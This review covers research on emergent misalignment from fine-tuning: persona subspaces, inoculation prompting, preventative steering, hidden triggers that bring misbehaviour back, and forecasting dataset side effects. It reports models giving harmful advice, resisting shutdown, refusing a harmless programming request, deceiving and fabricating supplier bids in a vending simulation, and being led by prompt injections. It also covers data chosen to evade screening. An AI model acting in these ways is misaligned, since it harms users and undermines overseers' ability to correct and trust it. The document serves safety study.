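Suppose the starting model gives nearly all its probability to a careful programmer, 1 in 10,000 to someone who is malicious about everything, and 1 in 1,000,000 to someone who is malicious only when handling code. The careful programmer would slip an unrequested vulnerability into an answer 1 percent of the time, and either malicious character would do so 50 percent of the time. Training on each such example multiplies the odds of either malicious character, relative to the careful one, by 50. After three examples, the broadly malicious character is 12.5 times as probable as the careful one. Both malicious characters predict the data equally well, so the broadly malicious one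 remains 100 times as probable as the one who is malicious only about code, however many examples follow. The breadth of the change therefore depends entirely on the probabilities before training.

The same calculation explains why training on insecure code does much less harm when the user requests the code for a security class. A careful programmer is as likely as a malicious one to write vulnerable code when asked for it, so the example doesn't change the odds that the programmer is malicious.

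Some of the evidence for this account comes from models' internal features. Marks and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on GPT-4o, which found that the feature that most strongly controls emergent misalignment is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. They also describe a model that was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although it had never been trained on an example of Pangolin doing so. A data rule that screened only for demonstrations of unwanted behavior would miss descriptions of that behavior.

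Marks and colleagues consider the strict Bayesian form of this account somewhat too strong. For example, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to gain new abilities, which choosing among existing characters would not explain. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behavior its persona explains. The account is therefore useful for thinking about which side effects are likely, but it does not provide a numerical limit on them.

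### Removing a persona during training

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. The model first wrote a response under a neutral instruction. Nadaf then had the model process that response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was the same both times, the difference in the model's activations came from the description of the speaker.

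Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four fields: medicine, finance, extreme sports and code. In each field, the four strongest directions among the differences defined a subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activations. On a scale where 1 means identical, the subspaces for different fields overlapped by 0.51 on average, while about 0.0008 would be expected for random subspaces.

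The main experiment removed the shared persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the operation replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − U Uᵀ h

For example, removing the first axis from the two-dimensional vector (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 27.7 percent of the time. Removing the persona subspace reduced the rate to 0.0 percent on all 83 test prompts, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5 percent.

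Nadaf also added the subspace to the activations of the original model, which had not been trained on bad advice. As the strength of the addition increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and finally 45.4 percent, while at least 98 percent of responses stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length had no such effect. The harmful behavior was therefore available in the model before fine-tuning.

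Limiting the weight update in the same way did nothing. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the weight gradients, so that the trained matrices could not change along those directions, 26.6 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7 percent without the restriction. Nadaf's explanation is that the changes that cause the misalignment lie in other weight directions. An update can write something else into the activations, and later layers may turn it into the persona. (The two experiments also trained different sets of matrices, so they are not a perfect comparison.)

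In the first experiment, the model also stopped giving bad advice in the field it was trained on, and its score for the trained behavior fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Losing that behavior is welcome when it is bad advice, but it means the method did not separate the broad change from the narrow one. The method may have removed the model's ability to play a reckless character at all. Nadaf also did not test a random subspace that carried as much of the model's ordinary activity as the persona subspace, so some of the effect could come from removing a highly active part of the activations, whatever it represents. All the results are for a single model.

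The timing of the removal also mattered. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model while it was answering eliminated only 36 percent of the misalignment. Editing the weights after training worked even less well. The edited model became misaligned again at the same injection strength as the unedited one, and about 97 percent of the persona direction had re-formed inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to clear.

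### Traits that nobody thought to extract

Nadaf found the subspace by contrasting reckless speakers with cautious ones. Blocking it worked on many kinds of question, but Nadaf tested for harmful answers, which a reckless speaker would be expected to give, and not for a 19th-century outlook or a fondness for owls.

There is little reason to expect the block to stop such traits. The subspace that Nadaf's four fields share has 8 of the 5,120 dimensions, so removing it takes away, on average, 0.16 percent of the squared length of an unrelated direction. A developer could also remove the directions for other traits, but would have to name each trait in advance, as with a bound on a named behavior. Removing more directions also leaves less of the model for useful learning.

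*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode a trait such as assertiveness differently depending on the persona they are using. The direction a developer extracts for a trait from the default assistant persona may therefore become less useful as the model moves away from that persona, which is when the developer would need it most.

A block can also fail during training. Nadaf cites two attempts to penalize unwanted directions during fine-tuning. In one, misalignment returned in the second pass through the data, and in the other, the trait returned along different directions. Nadaf's own block held through a second pass, perhaps because it removes the directions completely instead of penalizing them. That result is encouraging for the traits the block covers, but it doesn't prove that no dataset could get around it.

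One can also measure the starting model's sensitivity to the data without blocking anything. Nadaf computed the first training step on a dataset and estimated how much it would raise the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. The estimates were a good forecast of which prompts would change most, with a correlation across prompts of 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes measured up to 375 steps later in training.

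The first-step measure is a much worse way to choose between datasets. For steps of equal length, ordinary chat data had a larger estimated effect than insecure code, so a rule that admitted datasets by this measure would have ranked insecure code ahead of harmless chat. Insecure code scored only about 7 percent higher than the same code written for a class, and the free-form answers after training did not show that order. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for models trained on the classroom version.

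### Why the broad change is easier to learn

The Bayesian example assumes that the broadly malicious character starts out more probable than the narrow one. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) explain a similar advantage in terms of training. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. An efficient solution fits the data with a small change in the weights, and a stable one still fits after a small disturbance.

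The two-weight model illustrates the difference in efficiency. If it represents medical questions as (3, 1) and all others as (3, 0), the smallest update that teaches bad medical advice is again (0.3, 0.1), whose effect spreads to the other questions. This update has length 0.32, while the update that affects only medical questions, (0, 1), is more than three times as long. Both fit the medical examples perfectly, so nothing in ordinary training favors the longer one.

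Kaczér and colleagues noted that the narrow solution Soligo and colleagues reached with a KL penalty did not survive further training without the penalty. In the toy model, even a slight preference for short updates would likewise pull the solution from (0, 1) back to (0.3, 0.1) once nothing else held it in place.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could lead training to a narrow solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules, some that lowered the rate smoothly and others that repeatedly raised and lowered it. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the advice at least as well as the other but behaved better on unrelated questions. The differences shrank as they tested more questions, so most of the apparent improvement was probably noise. Changing the schedule is a fairly weak way to search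 for a narrow solution because it doesn't steer training toward one, so the result mainly shows that a developer is unlikely to find one by luck.

The same study gives a rough idea of how much the original model explains. Most of the fine-tuned models tended to give worse answers to the questions that the pretrained model had also answered worse, before it was trained as an assistant. The average correlation was about 0.30, which corresponds to only about 9 percent of the variation. Scores on individual questions also differed between harmful datasets. Zhang and colleagues point out that these scores would be almost the same if the model's history determined everything.

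### The dispute over a shared direction

If fine-tuning always brings out the same character, different harmful datasets should move a model's activations in the same direction. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that they do. For each misaligned model, they computed a direction from the average difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The directions from different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

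Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with data in other formats.

| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
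| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

The misalignment directions are similar when the datasets share a similar conversational format and differ when one of them is code, even if the content stays the same. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut this to 1.30 percent, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 percent. A developer who built a safeguard from one dataset and applied it to a model trained on another could make that model more misaligned.

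Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. In the fine-tuned models, harm fell with distance from the training data. In the instructed models, harm and distance had no consistent link, and their rank correlation ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 across four models and averaged −0.08. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch a model to a general evil persona.

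This is strong evidence against a single character that takes over everywhere, but it conflicts with Nadaf's results less than it seems to. Nadaf reports a similarity of 0.90 between directions in three misaligned models, but all three had trained on advice, the format in which Li and colleagues also found agreement. Nadaf's subspace also came from the starting model rather than from one misaligned model, and its four fields included code. Nobody has shown that removing this subspace during training would prevent misalignment from insecure code as well as it does from bad advice. The evidence so far suggests that the starting model already contains tendencies that several datasets can bring out, and that the data affects which ones appear and on which prompts.

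### Changing what the data implies

If a training response does harm because of what it implies about the speaker, a developer could change that implication without changing the response. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) do this by including an explicit request for the unwanted trait in the training prompts, then removing the request after training.

In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model still often wrote in capitals but answered in English. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" similarly prevented nearly all the broad misalignment from training on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular aesthetic preferences. The models still learned the narrow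 behavior in each dataset.

Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculating instruction makes the training responses less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This fits the formula for a single training step, in which responses that are already likely under the model produce smaller updates. Smaller updates don't fully explain the result, however, because Nadaf found that an inoculating instruction also turned the first step away from broad misalignment. A scrambled instruction of the same length had only about a tenth of this effect.

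The instruction has to describe the trait. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction that mentioned writing code, but not the errors in it, did not reduce misalignment. But in a dataset where insecure code appeared only when the prompt contained a special string, an instruction about "an unusual token" greatly weakened this hidden trigger without naming the string. A developer therefore has to suspect the right kind of problem, but can do so without knowing every detail.

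Measuring the original model's responses can help in choosing an instruction's wording. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in a small experiment that the more strongly an instruction brought out a trait in the original model, the better it worked as an inoculation. When the training responses were both playful and brief, the right instruction kept nearly all the playfulness and removed almost all the brevity. But if an instruction was too strong, training pushed the trait below its original level.

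### Steering during training

Preventative steering applies a similar idea to activations. A developer finds a direction for an unwanted trait, adds it to the activations during fine-tuning, and stops adding it afterwards. If the training data requires a trait at strength 5 and the added direction supplies 4, the weights need to learn only 1. If the developer subtracted the direction instead, the weights would have to learn 9. This may explain a result by Drake and Eberstadt, cited by Nadaf, in which steering a model away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24 to 51 percent.

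Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*) tested the version that adds the direction. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait scores from 4–34 percent to 89–100 percent. They also measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a set of tests unrelated to either trait. The table shows the results, in percent, with no steering and with the strongest steering they tried.

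| Model | Trait in the data | Trait score, steered | Harmful compliance, unsteered | Harmful compliance, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

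Steering against hallucination barely reduced hallucination in the Llama model but cut its harmful compliance by almost two thirds. In all three models, it changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Refusals mostly improved, partly because the hallucination data had badly weakened them. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In the larger Qwen model, harmful compliance on HarmBench stayed the same, but compliance with unsafe requests on another test rose from 42 to 59 percent.

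General knowledge scores changed by only a few points in each of these series, so a developer who checked only knowledge and the target trait would have missed the changes in refusals. Each result comes from a single run, but the shifts with the hallucination data are too large and consistent to dismiss. Steering can limit a chosen trait to some extent, but it has side effects of its own.

### Misbehavior that returns with the training context

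An intervention can also hide a trait without removing it. In the Bayesian example, the broadly malicious character was 100 times as probable as the one who was malicious only about code. Adding ten ordinary conversations with good answers to the data reverses the odds to about 10 to 1 in favor of the second character, because the second would always give such answers and the first would give them half the time. The model then seems safe in conversation but not when a prompt looks like code.

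Dubiński and colleagues found this pattern, which they call conditional misalignment, when they fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with ordinary chats. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. The rate was 22.3 percent when an instruction told it to format its answers as a Python string. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1 and 31.2 percent. The formatting instruction brought back the same broad kinds of harmful answers as before, not only insecure code.

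The cue for misaligned answers can also be the subject of a question. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish and contained something poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when a question described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned.

Training on good examples afterwards reduced misaligned answers more than mixing them in. A GPT-4o model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary chats gave misaligned answers only 0.41 percent of the time with the coding instruction. That was still about ten times its rate without the instruction.

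Inoculation prompting has the same weakness, sometimes in a more extreme form. In one experiment, it lowered the average rate of the unwanted behavior on ordinary prompts but raised the worst-case rate. Dubiński and colleagues tried to inoculate GPT-4.1 against the hidden Hitler persona by adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts. On prompts with the formatting instruction, seven of the ten resulting models gave Hitler's name at most 1 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent without inoculation. But when the researchers included the added sentence in the test prompts, the nine models in which inoculation had worked gave the name almost every time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the persona.

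The effect is weaker when the model writes its own training data. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained to answer trivia questions wrongly, under an instruction that asked for wrong answers. With that instruction in the test prompt, 11.6 percent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own responses, and 21.6 percent if another model had written them. Training on a chain of thought that explains the wrong answers also lowered the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1, from 6.3 to 3.1 percent. In Anthropic's production RL, the model writes its own responses and reasons before answering, which may be why inoculation works better there. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, but the reported tests did not include the inoculating instruction, unlike the GPT-4.1 test.

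Dubiński and colleagues note that someone who doesn't know what the harmful training data looked like is unlikely to guess the cues that trigger the behavior. A developer who still has the data can include its formats, subjects and instructions in the test prompts. Some cues would still be hard to anticipate, because a prompt sometimes triggered the behavior just by sharing a few words with an inoculating instruction.

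## Whether side effects can be foreseen by reading the data

A person or an AI model can also read a whole dataset before training and try to predict its effects. A good reader can look beyond topics and keywords and might notice, for example, that 90 harmless answers all fit Adolf Hitler. But reading can replace testing only if readers can foresee the side effects.

### Business training and dishonesty

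Anthropic failed to foresee a side effect of its own training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 explains that the previous version, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in holding its own against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8.

The card mentions this while discussing "training environments", a term that usually refers to RL. If the training was RL, a reader could have judged only the tasks and scoring in advance, not the model's responses.

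Dropping the training also removed some of the skill it was meant to teach. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. Opus 4.8 did not repeat Opus 4.7's misconduct in this test, but Anthropic reports that the newer model fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. At the highest reasoning effort, Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. At a lower setting, Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787 and Opus 4.7 with $7,971.

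The removed training probably doesn't explain the whole gap at the highest effort setting. Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, suggests in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that lost information also contributed. At that setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its record of earlier events more than twice as often and may have lost more details. The gap of about $2,200 at the lower setting is therefore a better guide to the training's effect.

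Opus 4.8 was also more vulnerable to some prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. When the models operated a computer without extra safeguards, single attacks succeeded 7.1 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.5 percent against Opus 4.7. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says the removed training is the likely reason. That is plausible, but in web browsing, attacks succeeded less often against Opus 4.8 (31.5 percent) than against Opus 4.7 (40.0 percent). However, the attackers had developed the web browsing attacks against Opus 4.7.

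Honesty improved in Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports in its launch announcement that the model was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. But the two versions differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from dropping the business training.

Similar misconduct has since returned in other Claude models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back toward the deceptive conduct of the models before Opus 4.8. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while reaching a record average balance of $11,182. The cause may differ in those models.

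### Correct examples that teach a wrong lesson

One can imagine, at least in hindsight, that training a model to drive a hard bargain might make it less honest. Other side effects come from data in which every example is correct. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for behavior that models had apparently picked up from accidental patterns in their training data. Developers assemble this data from many datasets, each meant to teach something specific, and a model can learn to associate the behavior a dataset teaches with a superficial feature of that dataset.

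When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and the correct answer was 13. GPT-5.1 responded with code to a list of suggestions such as going for a walk if it's sunny, perhaps because of the repeated "if". Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request involving invoices and vouchers. Murray and colleagues found these cases with an automated search for prompts that cause failures, so the cases don't show how often users run into such failures. But for most of the behaviors tested, the models still failed tens of percent of the time when the researchers reworded the prompts.

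The companies keep the training data for these models secret, so the researchers looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One of its datasets has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers correctly reject the premise. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

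Someone who checked those 250 answers would find nothing wrong with them, but the data had too few questions of the same form with a true premise. When Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of the 250 examples, or added questions about real inventions, the models denied fewer true facts and still rejected more than 90 percent of the false claims. Leaving out the rest of the pushback dataset also reduced the false denials, so the 250 examples were not their only cause.

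Other patterns are visible only to a reader who compares datasets. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85 percent of those uses are in a single coding dataset. The model sometimes answers elaborately worded requests with unrequested code. In one mathematics dataset, 23 percent of the prompts contain LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, compared with 0.07 percent in the other mathematics datasets. Most of the responses in that dataset use a Python algebra package, which Tülu 3 cannot run. Adding LaTeX to ordinary problems made the model use the package 50 percent more often, and its accuracy fell because it made up the package's output. This habit remained after the RL that followed SFT.

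The only evidence for some of these explanations is a correlation between the data and the behavior. The experiment on inventions provides stronger evidence because the researchers changed the data and retrained.

### A collection of ordinary-looking datasets

Until recently, researchers had only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, too few to test how well anyone can predict such effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data With Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection and used three measures to define which datasets belong in it.

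The first is elicitation. The researchers fine-tune a model on a dataset of about 150 prompts and responses, then ask it questions that might bring out a chosen behavior. An AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows the behavior. The dataset counts as eliciting the behavior if the average score is above the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's average score before fine-tuning.

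To measure naturalness, an AI model compares datasets two at a time and picks the one that looks more like part of a real training set. The results of many comparisons give each dataset a rating, like a chess player's. To measure surprise, three AI readers each examine the data and pick the behavior they expect from a list. The more of them pick wrongly, the more surprising the dataset is. In another version, one AI reader writes four guesses without a list.

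Ye and colleagues searched automatically for datasets that did well on these measures and collected 6,575 of them across eight behaviors, including threatening the user, resisting shutdown, acting distressed and answering as if from the 19th century. Many looked as natural to the AI judge as Tülu 3's real training data. One contains everyday questions and answers that have nothing to do with distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. For 20 percent of the collection, all three AI readers picked the wrong behavior, even though they knew the right one was on the list.

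The collection shows what is possible, but because the researchers searched for these datasets, the 20 percent applies only to what the search produced. The share among ordinary training datasets could be far smaller. The effects are also often modest.

The search used one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. To see whether the effects occurred only in that model, the researchers fine-tuned five other Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on every dataset. For 72 percent of the datasets, the same behavior increased in all five. The share was 84 percent for datasets whose behavior the AI readers had predicted and 53 percent for those that all three readers had missed.

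The most surprising datasets transfer less for two likely reasons. First, readers predict an effect from what the text means, and different models represent meaning in roughly similar ways. An effect that no reader can see in the text is more likely to depend on details of one model. For example, training on lists of numbers can pass on a preference for owls to a copy of the same model, but rarely to an unrelated one. Second, some surprising datasets may have had weak effects that passed the test by luck, which would make them hard to predict and repeat.

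### What researchers and AI models foresaw

Ye and colleagues also asked 25 machine-learning researchers to predict the effects. They excluded four who failed to identify the behavior in a dataset that openly displayed it. The other 21 each made eight predictions, 168 in total, on 64 datasets that ranged from unsurprising to very surprising. For each prediction, the participant saw ten examples, could open all 150, and chose one of the eight behaviors. The median time was 2.6 minutes.

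The participants were right 63 percent of the time (about 106 of 168), while random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Guessing would do this well because the researchers counted any behavior that a dataset increased as a correct answer, and a dataset increased four of the eight behaviors on average. When only the behavior that the search had aimed for counted as correct, the participants were right 21 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

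The best AI reader, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, was right 86 percent of the time but named the intended behavior only 57 percent of the time. When it missed that behavior, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 percent of the datasets increased. Someone who always gave that answer without reading the data would have been right about two thirds of the time, slightly more often than the human experts. The 57 percent is better evidence that the AI model found something in the data that people missed, because knowing which behavior is most common would not help much with that score.

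Surprisingly many different datasets made a model resist shutdown. Ye and colleagues believe fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had often answered with disclaimers or stock refusals. If so, part of the increase in resistance may come from fine-tuning in general. The elicitation test can't separate this from the effect of a particular dataset, because it compares each fine-tuned model with the original and not with one fine-tuned on ordinary data.

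The participants did worst on the most natural-looking datasets, where a company would most need them to do well. Among datasets that were equally surprising to the AI readers, participants scored 7 points above chance on the most natural-looking ones and 22 points above chance on the least natural-looking. A company's reviewer might spend far longer than 2.6 minutes on a dataset, but would also have far more than 150 examples to read and no list of eight behaviors to choose from.

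### Effects that do not reappear

Some of the datasets did not reproduce their effect when Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the model on them again. This is unsurprising given how they selected the datasets. A second, stronger AI judge confirmed 6,575 of 9,119 candidates, but it scored saved answers from the same fine-tuned models. It could therefore correct the first judge's mistakes but not detect effects that arose by chance in a single training run. The tests on five other models used new training runs, so chance can't explain most of the effects in the collection.

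When a dataset's effect varies between training runs, that variation limits how accurately anyone can predict the result from the data. Suppose a dataset increases a behavior in 70 percent of runs, depending on the random seed. A reader who knew this rate could do no better than to predict an increase every time, and would be right 70 percent of the time. The reader should therefore give a probability instead of declaring the data safe or unsafe.

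Testing can also miss the behavior. If it appears in 3 of every 10 training runs, a single trial run has a 70 percent chance of not showing it, and the next model trained on the same data may still have it. A clean trial run is evidence about the data, but the developer also has to test the model it releases.

### Forecasts before training

AI models might predict side effects better if they learned from the results of earlier fine-tunings. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking AI forecasters whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given kind of misbehavior by more than harmless fine-tuning would. They measured each kind of misbehavior with 200 multiple-choice questions. The forecasters had to make predictions for new datasets and for five models stronger than any in their training cases. The answer was yes in about 22 percent of the test cases.

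The table shows how often each forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where misbehavior increased than to one where it did not. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Forecaster | Pairs ranked correctly (percent) |
|---|---|
| The model to be fine-tuned, predicting its own behavior | 44.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 17 leading models | 65.3 |
| An open model trained on earlier outcomes | 68.2 |
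| A regression on four measures | 80.1 |

The most successful forecaster is a simple regression on four numbers. For the first, an AI model searches the dataset and rates how consistently it encourages a given misbehavior. The second is the highest such rating for any kind of misbehavior, which serves as a measure of how bad the data is in general. The other two are how often the misbehavior increased in earlier fine-tunings and how often the starting model already shows it. Of the two ratings, the regression relies almost entirely on the general one, so it may be better at recognizing bad data than at predicting which misbehavior the data will cause.

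Most of the improvement came from having the four numbers. When Chen and colleagues gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol, it ranked 78.5 percent of pairs correctly. But its probabilities were poor as measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the misbehavior increased and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.206, worse than the regression's 0.134 and the score of about 0.172 from always forecasting 22 percent.

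Without those numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right only 48.8 percent of the time on a test set with equal numbers of yes and no cases. Its 86 percent in the other study came from a very different task. There it could assume that the dataset had increased at least one of eight behaviors, and it could pick the most likely one. In the yes-or-no test, it had to judge one particular misbehavior, and the data might have had no effect at all.

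Unlike the predictions by Wang and colleagues, these forecasts do not need the model's activations, so a customer could make them for a proprietary model. But Chen and colleagues tested only SFT on datasets of 1,000 examples, and multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in conversation. When they used the forecasts to choose examples to delete, the models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

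### Screening 1,000 datasets

Suppose a developer has 1,000 datasets to screen and an AI reader that judges both harmful and harmless ones correctly 86 percent of the time. That figure is generous because it comes from an easier task, picking a behavior from a list. The result depends on how many of the datasets are harmful. The table uses either 22 percent, borrowed from the share of yes cases in the forecasting test, or 2 percent, an invented figure for a developer whose data is mostly good.

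| | 22 percent harmful | 2 percent harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful datasets rejected | 189 | 17 |
| Harmful datasets approved | 31 | 3 |
| Harmless datasets rejected | 109 | 137 |
| Harmless datasets approved | 671 | 843 |

In the first case, screening reduces the share of harmful datasets from 22 percent of all datasets to 4.4 percent of those approved, and the rejected datasets are a good place to start testing. But the developer would still approve 31 harmful datasets without knowing which they were. In the second case, only 3 harmful datasets are approved, but about eight of every nine rejected datasets are harmless. A reader who approved everything there would be right 98 percent of the time, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of how useful a reader is.

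The best forecaster that Chen and colleagues tested was right 69.7 percent of the time when yes and no cases were equally common. If it were that accurate on both harmful and harmless datasets, it would approve 67 of the 220 harmful datasets in the first case and reject 236 harmless ones.

These numbers also apply only if nobody chose the data to get past the reader. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that AI readers misjudge. Someone who did the same could submit only those datasets, and the reader's average accuracy would then mean very little.

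A correct judgment about each dataset alone may not hold when the developer trains on the approved datasets together. In the small models that Clarke and colleagues trained, for example, adding modern bird names for other users greatly strengthened the effect of the outdated names for Michael. The questions about false inventions, by contrast, were safe only when combined with questions about real inventions. A reader would have to see the whole mixture to judge either case.
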